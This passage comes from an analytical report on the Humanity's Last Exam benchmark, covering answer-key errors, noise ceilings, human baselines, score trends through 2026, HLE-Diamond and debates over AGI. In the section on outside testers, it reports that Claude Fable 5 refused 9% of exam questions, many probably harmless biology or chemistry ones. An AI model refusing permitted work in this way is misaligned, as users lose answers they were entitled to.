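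Cases like this show that disagreement doesn't always mean there is an error. The reviewer may be mistaken, or the wording may allow two good answers. An auditor can also miss an error by making the same mistake as the author.

#### How models did on the flawed questions

The next table compares scores on the corrected questions, before and after the changes, with scores on the rest of the text-only exam. The last column is calculated from the published results, assuming the corrected questions make up 26% of the total.

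| Model | Flawed questions as first published | Same questions after correction | Rest of the text-only exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 (fast version) | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Grok 4.1 did much better on the corrected questions than on the rest of the exam, and GPT-5.2 also did clearly better on them. The screening would produce this gap because it kept easy questions if their official answers were wrong, and these questions are easier than the others once the answers are fixed.

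Another possible explanation is that some of the new official answers are mistakes that several models share, since AI models helped propose the corrections. The rest of the exam also includes the uncertain questions, some of which probably have wrong official answers that lower scores. All three effects may have contributed, and the published totals don't separate them.

The corrections did not change the order of the seven listed models. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, Claude Opus 4.6 second and GPT-5.2 third, although Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, about the average, so there is no sign that the researchers favoured it. Zhai and colleagues did not test Deep Think, but errors in the answer key probably explain little of its 8.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6, because the corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro and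 Claude Opus 4.6 by almost the same amount.

Flawed questions also make models look more overconfident than they are. A model that is right and confident still adds to its calibration error if the official answer is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the text-only exam fell from 45% to 36%.

### Calculating the noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect solver could expect, given the errors in the answer key. The simplest estimate assumes that the disputed 15.4% of answers are all wrong and that a perfect solver never matches one of them. The ceiling would then be 100% − 15.4% = 84.6%.

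On the same assumptions, Deep Think's 1,210 correct answers all came from the 2,115 sound questions, so it solved about 57% of those. The 385 flawed questions would account for up to 30% of its roughly 1,290 wrong answers, and the rest would be mistakes on sound questions.

Deep Think also scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but this is a coincidence. The 84.6% here is 100% minus an error rate.

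The assumption that nobody matches a flawed answer is too strict. The seven models listed in Zhai and colleagues' main table scored between 8% and 20% on the flawed questions as first published. A model can earn credit on such a question if the official answer is right despite faulty wording, or if the model makes the same mistake as the question's writer. It might also guess the official answer or have memorised it.

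Let *e* be the share of flawed questions and *m* the share of those on which the solver still matches the official answer. The ceiling is then:

1 − *e*(1 − *m*)

If Deep Think matched the same share of flawed answers, its accuracy on the sound questions was:

(0.484 − *em*) / (1 − *e*)

The table shows the results for several values. The 10.4% and 20.4% are the ends of the margin of error around the makers' estimate, and the 26% comes from HLE-Verified.

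| Flawed questions | Flawed answers matched | Ceiling | Deep Think on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4% | 0% | 89.6% | 54% |
| 15.4% | 0% | 84.6% | 57% |
| 15.4% | 20% | 87.7% | 54% |
| 20.4% | 0% | 79.6% | 61% |
| 26% | 0% | 74.0% | 65% |
| 26% | 20% | 79.2% | 58% |

The ceiling is therefore probably between 75% and 90%. Deep Think's 48.4% was far below even the low end of that range, so in February 2026 better models could still score much higher. Errors in the exam would matter much more for a model in the high seventies, because nobody could easily tell whether its remaining failures were its own mistakes.

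The ceiling applies to a solver that works out the true answers, since one that has memorised the answer key would also reproduce its mistakes. A score far above 90% would therefore be a reason to suspect leaked answers, unless most of the disputed answers turned out to be right.

### HLE-Rolling

The exam's makers are addressing this with HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they keep correcting and updating. When they announced the plan in the *Nature* paper, they said researchers should have another test to use once leading models reach the noise ceiling on the original.

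Scale Labs announced a new release on 17 September 2026. It said the Center for AI Safety had spent the past year cleaning up the questions with internal checks and feedback from outside experts, and had replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set.

Correcting an answer usually raises a strong model's score, while replacing an easy question with a hard one lowers it. A score on HLE-Rolling therefore can't be compared directly with Deep Think's 48.4%, and a change of a few points could come entirely from the new mix of questions. Researchers who use HLE-Rolling will need to say which release they tested.

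The announcement did not include a new disagreement rate, so it is hard to know how far the cleaning has raised the highest attainable score. The harder replacement questions could introduce new errors, since difficult questions are difficult to check.

### Do human experts score 90%?

Live Science compared Deep Think's 48.4% with a figure of around 90% for human experts, which makes the model look barely more than half as good as a specialist. It named no study in the sentence that gives the 90% figure. The exam's makers refer in the *Nature* paper to a gap between language models and the "expert human frontier", but neither the paper's main text nor the preprint by Phan and colleagues gives a score for people.

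It is unclear where the figure first appeared. It may have come from MMLU, an older benchmark on which Hendrycks and colleagues estimated in 2020 that experts would score about 89.8%. They based that estimate on top human candidates' results on real exams where they had them, and on educated guesses elsewhere. If so, the figure describes a different and much easier test than HLE. This is only a guess, and the figure could also be a rough estimate of what specialists ought to score.

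Other articles make a similar claim without giving a number. Neuroscience News' *"Humanity's Last Exam"* states that no single person could pass the entire exam but that an expert would easily answer the questions in their own field.

The makers' audits give reason to doubt "easily". For a quarter of the questions in the biology, chemistry and health review, at least one expert rejected the official answer. Some of those experts were wrong because they didn't know a paper or concept that a colleague knew. An expert who can miss something like that while reviewing an answer can also miss it while taking the exam.

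A score of 90% is also hard to reconcile with the disagreement rate. If 15.4% of official answers are wrong, an expert who solved every sound question would score 84.6%. To reach 90%, the expert would also have to match about 35% of the wrong answers. Even an expert who solved 95% of the sound questions would score only about 80% without such matches. The 90% could be right only if many of the disputed answers are correct, or if experts often make the same mistakes as the question writers.

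The makers' audit doesn't imply a human score of 84.6% either. The student auditors solved the questions but then discussed the disputed ones with the organizers and authors, and the 15.4% reflects the conclusions after those discussions. The makers have not published how often the students got the official answer on their own, which would have been the closest thing to a human baseline.

### What a real human baseline requires

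GPQA, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how researchers can measure a human expert score. Rein and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with 448 questions, each with four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. They had people other than the authors answer the questions. Some had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field, and others were highly skilled in a different field.

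The experts scored 65%, or 74% when the researchers set aside clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The non-experts scored 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question.

Experts answering questions in their own broad field, on a test written by people with similar training, scored well below 90%. This doesn't show what experts would score on HLE, where the questions are different and mostly not multiple-choice, but it does suggest that nobody should assume a figure of 90% without testing it.

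The two GPQA expert scores also differ by nine points depending on how the researchers treated admitted mistakes. A human baseline for HLE would need similar rules, including how closely a person's speciality must match the question, how long they may take, and whether they may use books or the internet. An ornithologist who has never dissected a hummingbird's tail may do no better than a chemist on the question about its tendons, but could perhaps find the answer after a day in a library.

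Cost is one likely reason nobody has done this. If two experts each spent an hour on every one of the 2,500 questions, at $100 an hour, the bill would be $500,000, as much as the exam's prize pool. A smaller study, with 200 randomly chosen questions and one well-matched expert for each, would cost $20,000 under the same assumptions. If experts really score 90%, its margin of error would be about four points, small enough to tell 90% from 65%.

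Even a good human baseline would favour people in one respect, because the exam's makers removed questions that AI models could answer but did not remove those that human experts found easy.

A single person is not a fair comparison either. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. A mathematician who answered 90% of those questions correctly and guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions in other subjects would score about 40%, less than Deep Think. A chemist with the same accuracy in chemistry would score about 11%. Both figures are probably overestimates, because mathematicians and chemists specialise within their disciplines, so few would reach 90% across the whole subject.

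By that standard, Deep Think would beat almost anyone alive, but mainly because no person studies 100 subjects. The 90% figure instead compares one AI system answering every question with a different specialist answering each one. Comparing the model with specialists one subject at a time, under the same rules on time and tools, would be more informative.

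## How fast have scores risen, and how long did the record last?

Deep Think's 48.4% was the highest published score without tools for 54 days. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI's o1 had scored 8.0% when the exam came out in January 2025. Deep Think scored 40 points higher about a year later, a rise of roughly three points a month.

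### The first year

Phan and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%. On the text questions alone, o3-mini scored 13.4%, compared with 7.8% for o1. o3-mini is a small reasoning model that also grades the exam by comparing each answer with the key. The organizers had used o1 but not o3-mini to filter the questions, which gave o3-mini an advantage. The advantage was probably small, since DeepSeek R1 wasn't used in the filtering either and scored only about as well as o1.

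In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research scored 26.6%. This agent, built on o3, searches the web and can spend five to 30 minutes on a task. According to McKenna, OpenAI reported the largest gains in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. McKenna's article called the score a nearly threefold jump over o1 and R1, but those two models had worked without tools, so the jump reflects both a better model and the ability to look things up.

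Scores rose more slowly without tools. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) shows that on 10 April the best model on the exam makers' leaderboard, which excludes systems with tools, scored 18.8%, and the next best scored 9.2%.

The table lists the main steps up to September 2026. Scores cover the full exam unless marked, and the 26.6% and 18.8% scores come from the exam's slightly larger first version.

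| Date | System | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | Not given |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Not given |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% (text only) | Not given |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | Not given | 26.6% |
| April 2025 | Top entry on Scale's leaderboard | 18.8% | Not given |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | Not given | 44.4% |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 34.8% | Not given |
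| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| 4 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, first version | 41.0% | Not given |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6% | 50.0% |
| 29 December 2025 | Zoom Federated AI | Not given | 53.0% |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 65.0% |

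Models without tools usually reached a given score some months after systems with tools. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% with tools, and Deep Think beat that without them seven months later. Claude Mythos Preview, also without tools, beat Zoom's tool-assisted 53.0% after just over three months.

Records in this period were usually short-lived. The December version of Deep Think held the no-tools record for 70 days, until Google's upgraded version beat it.

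### The 50% forecast

In their January 2025 preprint, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% on the exam by the end of that year. According to McKenna, Hendrycks thought that once models scored over 50%, it would be safe to say that they were a match for humans on this kind of test.

The forecast that scores would pass 50% by the end of 2025 came true with two days to spare, for systems using tools. On 29 December 2025, Zoom reported 53.0% on the full exam for a system that combined several companies' models. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 50.0% on 11 December, which was not above the threshold. Grok 4 Heavy had passed 50% in July, but only on the text questions.

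The best published score without tools at the end of 2025 was 41.0%, nine points short of the forecast 50%. No-tools scores are probably the fairer test of the forecast, because the benchmark's makers ran their own tests without tools. The first no-tools score above 50% came on 7 April 2026, just over three months late.

A forecast that something "could plausibly" happen is hard to prove wrong. Still, the makers gave theirs when the leading models scored below 10%, and being three months off on a fivefold rise is a good result. They were much closer than Frank Downing, a director of research at the investment firm ARK Invest. McKenna quotes a February 2025 note in which Downing wrote that the exam "could be saturated within the next 12 months". A year later the best score on the full exam, even with tools, was Poetiq's 55.0%, well below the roughly 90% at which researchers usually call a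 benchmark saturated.

### The model that broke the record

Claude Mythos Preview's 56.8% is equivalent to 1,420 correct answers, 210 more than Deep Think. Its 8.4-point lead matches Deep Think's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The lead is about six standard errors, too large to be due to chance. Anthropic ran the model at maximum effort and averaged its results over five trials, so an unusually lucky run can't explain much of the score either.

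Anthropic compared the new model with Claude Opus 4.6 (40.0% without tools), GPT-5.4 (39.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.4%), but not with Deep Think. This made the new model's lead over its best rival look like 12.4 points instead of 8.4. Google had similarly left GPT-5.2 Pro out of its comparison in February.

The result has some of the same weaknesses as Deep Think's. Anthropic measured it with its own Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and most outsiders could not use the model to check the score. Leaked answers may also be a problem. For the run with tools, Anthropic blocked websites and reviewed transcripts much as it had for Claude Opus 4.6. These checks don't address answers the model memorised in training, and Anthropic's account of its HLE runs doesn't include an estimate of how many there might be.

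Anthropic's results for other benchmarks show that the concern is real. It left out its score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it had found a large fraction of the images in its training data. For BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts that a model must find online, it thought some leaked answers had probably entered the training data despite its efforts to keep them out.

To estimate how much memorisation mattered, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview the BrowseComp questions with no tools and with thinking turned off. The model got 24.0% right, but some of its responses were long and contained real deduction. Among the short responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considered a better upper limit on memorisation. A similar test on HLE would be harder to interpret, since a model could have learned the name of Jason's great-grandfather from general reading, but it would show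 how many questions the model can answer without working them out.

With tools, Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7%, well above the February systems. Progress after that looks slower, at least among Anthropic's models. Digital Pakistan reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reached 65.0% with tools. The 0.3-point difference is seven or eight questions and could easily be chance. Fable models also have stricter safeguards than Mythos models, which may have kept Fable 5.1 from answering some questions correctly. Errors in the answer key will also slow progress as scores approach the noise ceiling, which is probably between 75% and 90%.

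### Lists that mix scores

Anyone who looks up the record after April 2026 is likely to find several answers. The AI product directory There's An AI For That, which also collects benchmark scores, put Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (46.9%), Meta's Muse Spark (42.8%) and GPT-5.5 (41.4%). All four models came out in April 2026.

The directory doesn't separate scores with and without tools. The 54.0% is almost certainly a score with tools, because Kimi K2.5, the previous version, scored 30.1% without tools and 50.2% with them in January. The score for Claude Opus 4.7 is probably without tools, because its predecessor had reached about 53% with them.

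LLM Stats, a similar site, ranked Claude Mythos Preview first in May 2026 with 64.7%, followed by Muse Spark with 58.4% and GPT-5.5 Pro with 57.2%. Claude Mythos Preview's score is the one with tools, and the other two probably are too. Muse Spark's score on the other site is only 42.8%. Tools, a mode that uses more computation, or both could explain the gap.

Zoom cited this confusion as a reason for starting its own leaderboard. It wrote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all gave the wrong answer when asked for the best score on the exam.

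### Why outside testers get different scores

Two measurements of the same model can differ by more than ten points. Anthropic reported 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, but Scale Labs measured 36.2% in May, a gap too large for chance to explain. Company scores are not always higher, though. Scale's score for Gemini 3.1 Pro was two points above Google's.

One common reason for such gaps is the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. On Artificial Analysis's combined index of nine benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest usually matters much less. On HLE, it raised Claude Opus 5's score from 54.4% to 54.9%. A company has good reason to publish the score from its model's best setting, while an outside tester who pays for every token may choose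 a cheaper one.

Testers also use different questions. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* covers only the 2,158 text questions, so that it can include models that can't read images. Leaving out the image questions has usually raised recent systems' scores by about two points. The choice of judge model can also change scores, but by less.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, refused 9% of the HLE questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable is the same model as Mythos but has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains for the latest version. Many of the refused questions were probably harmless ones about biology or chemistry, which together make up 18% of the exam.

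How a tester handles refused questions can change a model's score by several points. Suppose a model refuses 9% of the questions and solves 58% of the others. It scores 53% if the tester counts refusals as wrong, and 58% if the tester drops those questions. If the tester gives the refused questions to another model, which answers 40% of them correctly, the combined score is about 56%.

By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback led Artificial Analysis's HLE leaderboard with 55.5%, up from the 53% that *Claude's Benchmark Problems* had reported in June. The 55.5% is partly Opus 4.8's score, because it answered when Fable 5 refused. Claude Opus 5 was second with 54.9% and used no fallback, so its score better shows what a single model could do.

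Claude Opus 5's 54.9% covers only text questions, but it is strong evidence that the model would beat 48.4% on the full exam. That score is about 1,185 correct answers, so Claude Opus 5 would pass Deep Think's 1,210 by correctly answering just 26 of the 342 questions with images, or about one in 13.

Scale Labs tests models on all 2,500 questions. In late November 2026, the top score on its leaderboard was 54.80%, plus or minus 1.94 points. The lower end of that range, 52.9%, is above the upper end of Deep Think's, 50.4%, so the leader was significantly better even by Scale's strict rule. It was also the only entry above the 48.4% that Google reported for Deep Think in February. The next highest score was 46.50%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest models on the list, had 46.12%.

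The best outside results, 55.5% and 54.80%, are slightly lower than the 56.8% Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Neither outside result is for that model, and the gap is small enough to come from differences in how the testers ran the exam, so it does not show that later models were worse.

### HLE-Diamond

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The company's methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original exam as a legacy test. Artificial Analysis runs each model on HLE-Diamond once, without tools, and uses a language model to compare each answer with the key.

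The company called the change an upgrade but gave no detailed reason. Question quality is a more likely reason than saturation, since the original answer key has known errors and the leading score on the company's HLE leaderboard was only 55.5% in August. The new version also costs less to run, with fewer than half as many questions as the text-only exam, and it scores reasoning and knowledge separately, which the original does not.

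HLE-Diamond doesn't remove the risk of memorised answers. In the same update, Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its index to benchmarks with private questions or answers, but does not list HLE-Diamond among them.

Artificial Analysis published separate reasoning and knowledge scores for the two leading models:

| Model | Reasoning (500 questions) | Knowledge (500 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
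| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 60%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, the highest among models whose developers release their weights or plan to.

Claude Opus 5.5's entire lead over GPT-6 Astra comes from the knowledge questions, where it scored eight points higher. With 500 questions, the margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the gap is probably real. The four-point gap in the total score is just within its margin of error of about four points.

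Claude Opus 5.5 scored 20 points higher on reasoning questions than on knowledge questions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 28 points higher. Extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and in this test the model can't look one up. Search would probably raise the knowledge scores more than the reasoning scores. Knowledge questions are also hard for reviewers to check, so the official answers in that half may still contain more errors.

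Scale Labs also runs HLE-Diamond, and its scores are lower. In October its top two entries scored 60.6% and 55.0%, each with a margin of error of about three points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was third with 53.2%. The two testers may not have tested the same models, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean Scale's test was harder or its marking stricter.

Gemini 4 Argon scored 53.2%, about five points above Deep Think's 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, almost 20 points above it. These differences are not valid measures of improvement, because the questions are different. Repairing flawed questions can also raise an unchanged model's score by several points, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in HLE-Verified.

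Scores also depend on the mix of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 would score 72% if 70% of HLE-Diamond tested reasoning, and 64% if 30% did. The original exam has no official split between reasoning and other questions, so nobody can adjust the 48.4% to match HLE-Diamond's mix.

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, too late for the October results. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the two models had set new highs on a variety of outside benchmarks. Google DeepMind's product page for Deep Think still gives the February score on the original exam. Measuring how far newer models have surpassed the February version of Deep Think would require running that version on HLE-Diamond, or running the newer models on the original 2,500 questions under Google's conditions.

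## Why did experts say that the score does not mean AGI has arrived?

Live Science quoted two sources to explain why a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not show artificial general intelligence (AGI). The exam's makers wrote that it tests models on closed-ended questions rather than research. Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist at the University of Delaware, said that a truly intelligent machine would have to do well on the exam, but that doing well would not prove it was intelligent. The makers first published their statement in January 2025, and Schottdorf was answering a hypothetical question, so neither was talking about Deep Think.

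### Who said it, and when

Live Science reported that experts "stress" that the 48.4% does not indicate the arrival of AGI, but those experts, the makers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), wrote their warning before the result. They said that high accuracy on HLE "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". Phan and colleagues first made this point in a preprint, when no model they had tested scored even 10%. They repeated it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which *Nature* accepted 11 weeks before Google's announcement. They made one useful change in the *Nature* version, citing a paper that defines "artificial general intelligence", a term the preprint had put in quotation marks and left undefined.

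Schottdorf, who wrote one of the exam's questions, made his remark in *Creating Humanity's Last Exam*, an interview with his university's news site, UDaily. Asked what it would tell the world if an AI program aced his question, he said it would show that the program was very good at answering very hard questions, and then made the remark that Live Science quoted. He also said, in comments Live Science left out, that too many other things were still missing and that some solutions might have leaked onto the internet. The interview doesn't mention Deep Think or any other model.

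Both arguments are about what the exam can show, so they apply to any score, including 48.4%. But Live Science overstated the first one. It reported that the exam's makers said a high score is "in no way indicative" of AGI, but they had written that a high score "alone" would not suggest AGI.

The difference matters because a result can be evidence for something without settling it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new system is an AGI. An AGI would have a 90% chance of scoring at least 48% on the exam, and any other system a 30% chance. After seeing such a score, the observer should raise the 5% to:

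(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

With these invented numbers, the score nearly triples the chance that the system is an AGI, but the system probably still isn't one. The score would be "in no way indicative" only if AGI and non-AGI systems were equally likely to reach it.

### Two errors about other tests

MMLU, the older general benchmark, covers 57 subjects, including law and US history, although Live Science described it as focusing mainly on coding and mathematics. That description fits HLE better, since mathematics and computer science make up 51% of its questions. The two tests differ mainly in how hard their questions are.

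The article's other error was to date Deep Think's 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles a week after the HLE score, although Google announced both together. The article cited the gap between the two scores as an example of how ARC-AGI suffers from memorisation and searchable answers, problems that HLE was meant to address. The gap can't show these flaws, because ARC-AGI-2 may just suit the model better. Memorisation is also a greater worry for HLE, whose questions and answers are public.

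### Answering questions and doing research

HLE's makers argue that the exam consists of structured academic problems, while research is open-ended. Google's announcement supports their argument. Google said it had developed the upgrade for research challenges that often have no single correct solution and involve messy or incomplete data. HLE's submission rules excluded such problems, so the 48.4% score doesn't measure how well Deep Think handles them.

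The day before the announcement, Luong and Mirrokni wrote that Deep Think was solving professional research problems in mathematics, physics and computer science "under direction from expert mathematicians and scientists". This direction could have ranged from choosing the problem to correcting each step. People were guiding the work in either case, so it does not show the "autonomous research capabilities" that the exam's makers had in mind.

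The ability to do autonomous research is also distinct from AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which the *Nature* article cites, defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Most well-educated adults are not researchers, so an AGI by this definition might be unable to do original research. A system that did excellent research in one field might still lack the breadth the definition requires. The paper uses a different term, "recursive AI", for a system that could carry out all of AI research and development without people.

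### Failing at easy things

If a high HLE score were sufficient for general intelligence, a model that did well should also cope with tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam*, a paper published on 24 November 2026 by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on such tasks.

The researchers started with social media posts in which people shared elementary mistakes by new models. From these and other examples, they identified 23 basic skills and wrote new prompts for each. A prompt qualified only if it was simple to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a leading model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. One of the five was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model underlying Deep Think. The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts.

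One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front aren't steaming. The answer is four. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models could do the tasks, but not consistently. They answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But when they had to answer correctly on every try and on every related prompt in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues call this lower limit the reliability floor.

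Simple arithmetic explains much of that fall. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries gets all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Long tasks are difficult for the same reason. A research project with 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, would succeed only 54% of the time if any mistake ruined the result. HLE does not measure this weakness, because a mistake on one question has no effect on the next.

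Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Deep Think adds extra reasoning to its underlying model, so it would probably do little to prevent these errors.

The results support Schottdorf's claim that a high score is not sufficient, but they make models look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers chose prompts that at least one model had failed, much as HLE's makers did, so models would fail less often on ordinary easy questions. People make careless mistakes too. The researchers say only that a majority of people can complete the tasks, so a model that is right 97% of the time may not be far behind a tired adult.

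### What Schottdorf thinks is missing

Schottdorf told UDaily that a fundamental limitation of AI is its lack of experience of the physical world. He said some people submitted questions like where on Earth someone is if they are standing on a beach at ten in the morning and the sun is 12 degrees above the horizon. He said solving this takes trigonometry and a mental representation of the physical process, which machines typically don't form.

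As he told it, the question leaves out the date. If it is an equinox, and ten o'clock means two hours before the sun is highest, the sun still has 30° to turn. Its height *h* and the latitude *φ* are then related by:

sin *h* = cos *φ* × cos 30°

With *h* = 12°, cos *φ* is about 0.24, so the beach is at about 76° north or south, well inside the polar regions. The time zone would narrow down the longitude.

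A solver who knows the formula can get this answer without picturing a beach, and HLE marks only the answer. A correct answer therefore wouldn't show that a model had the representation Schottdorf describes. This supports his view that a high score is not enough, but it also means the exam can't confirm his claim that machines lack such representations. He gave no other evidence for that claim in the interview.

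He also said that people work out how the world is structured from far fewer examples than AI models need, and he called this the key missing step. HLE doesn't measure this ability, since a model gets the same credit for an answer whether it learned to produce it from a few examples or trillions of words.

### Is a high score even necessary?

Schottdorf also said that doing well on HLE is necessary for true intelligence. This is harder to defend, because by that standard hardly anyone would have general intelligence. Even an excellent mathematician would probably score no more than about 40%, and most other people far less.

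Schottdorf's own question shows the problem. Solvers see an image of a poem and have to say when its author was born. To do this, they must recognise the font and the language and then identify the author. Schottdorf told UDaily that this isn't hard for people who can read the font and speak the language. People who can't may be just as intelligent.

He may have meant only that a language model should know more than a person because it was trained on far more text than anyone has read. But that makes HLE a test of how well a model uses that text, which is different from general intelligence.

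The 2025 definition of AGI, which Hendrycks helped write, also conflicts with the claim. It sets the standard at what well-educated individuals can often do, and explicitly not at the combined knowledge of all of them. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to GPT-5, the model got nine of ten points for general knowledge and all ten for mathematics, which put it at or near an educated adult's level in both areas. Yet GPT-5 scored only 25.3% on HLE.

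Mathematical results from 2026 show that a near-perfect score isn't necessary for research either. In late November 2026, the top score on Scale's leaderboard for the full exam was still only 54.80%. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The original Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

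AI can do mathematics at this level and still score only 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, partly because the exam covers many subjects, so the total is a poor measure of mathematical ability. Errors in the answer key also lower scores.

Checking matters too. With Lean, a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, because the computer recognises a valid proof. Suppose each independent attempt has a chance of one in a thousand. After 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

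1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On HLE, where one final answer counts and nothing confirms it, the same system would almost always fail a question that hard.

These results are much better evidence of research ability than any exam score, but they don't fully demonstrate independent research, because people had posed both problems long before and Kelly and colleagues describe the Navier–Stokes work as AI-assisted. The results don't establish AGI either, since a system that can prove theorems may also be poor at many other things.

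### Do exam scores mean the same thing for machines?

The University of Sydney essay appeared in the same week as the *Nature* paper, when Gemini 3 Pro led the makers' leaderboard with 38.3%. It goes further than the makers or Schottdorf by rejecting the idea that benchmarks such as HLE chart a path towards AGI at all, and it gives three reasons.

The first reason is that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. A student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, but a model with the same score can produce correct-looking answers and still may not be able to advise a nervous client. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* support this argument. Someone who could pass the bar exam could almost certainly count coffee mugs, but the results show that this inference is less safe for a model.

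However, the essay's conclusion that for AI a test measures "only performance on the test itself" is too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found many abilities of AI systems are highly correlated with the amount of computation used to train them. A model's score on one test therefore helps predict its scores on others, though imperfectly.

The second reason is that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different. People learn continuously and have needs, goals and bodies. According to the University of Sydney essay, language models take their abilities from patterns in text and "don't really learn". Part of this can be tested. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new long-term memories and compared the result to amnesia. The essay also says that there is "nothing underneath" the models' language. No exam score could confirm or refute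 that, and it would not matter under a definition of AGI based on what a system can do.

The third reason is that developers are in effect cramming for the exam. According to the essay, higher scores mean only that models have become better at the kinds of questions HLE contains. Training aimed at the exam may well explain part of the rise, since nobody has published scores on the private questions. But it can't explain everything models have achieved, because the new mathematical results they produced in 2026 weren't in any answer key.

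The University of Sydney essay also quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who said that what makes us human is "our ability to evolve and tackle previously unimaginable questions". The 2026 results in mathematics only partly meet this standard, because they concern very hard questions that mathematicians had already imagined.

### The case for taking the score seriously

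Some coverage of Google's announcement raised the question of whether AGI had arrived. The exam result alone couldn't show that it had, but the question was reasonable. Deep Think correctly answered about 1,210 expert-written questions across more subjects than any person studies, and the exam's makers had chosen those questions because earlier models failed them.

Many researchers have treated this sort of breadth as a sign of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recalls the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which pointed to GPT-4's ability to solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. HLE covers all of these fields except perhaps law, at a much higher level. Psychologists also test knowledge when they measure people's intelligence.

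Critics of AI have sometimes also treated specialised expertise as a sign of intelligence. A Neuroscience News article about early models' poor results on HLE included a quotation saying that intelligence is about "depth, context and specialized expertise". If lacking that expertise counted against early models, having a lot of it should count in favour of later ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as AI masters tasks that people once thought required human intellect. When the best models were still failing more than nine questions in ten, HLE's makers wrote that a high score would not be enough to show AGI, so they can't fairly be accused of shifting the criteria.

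### How the answer depends on the definition

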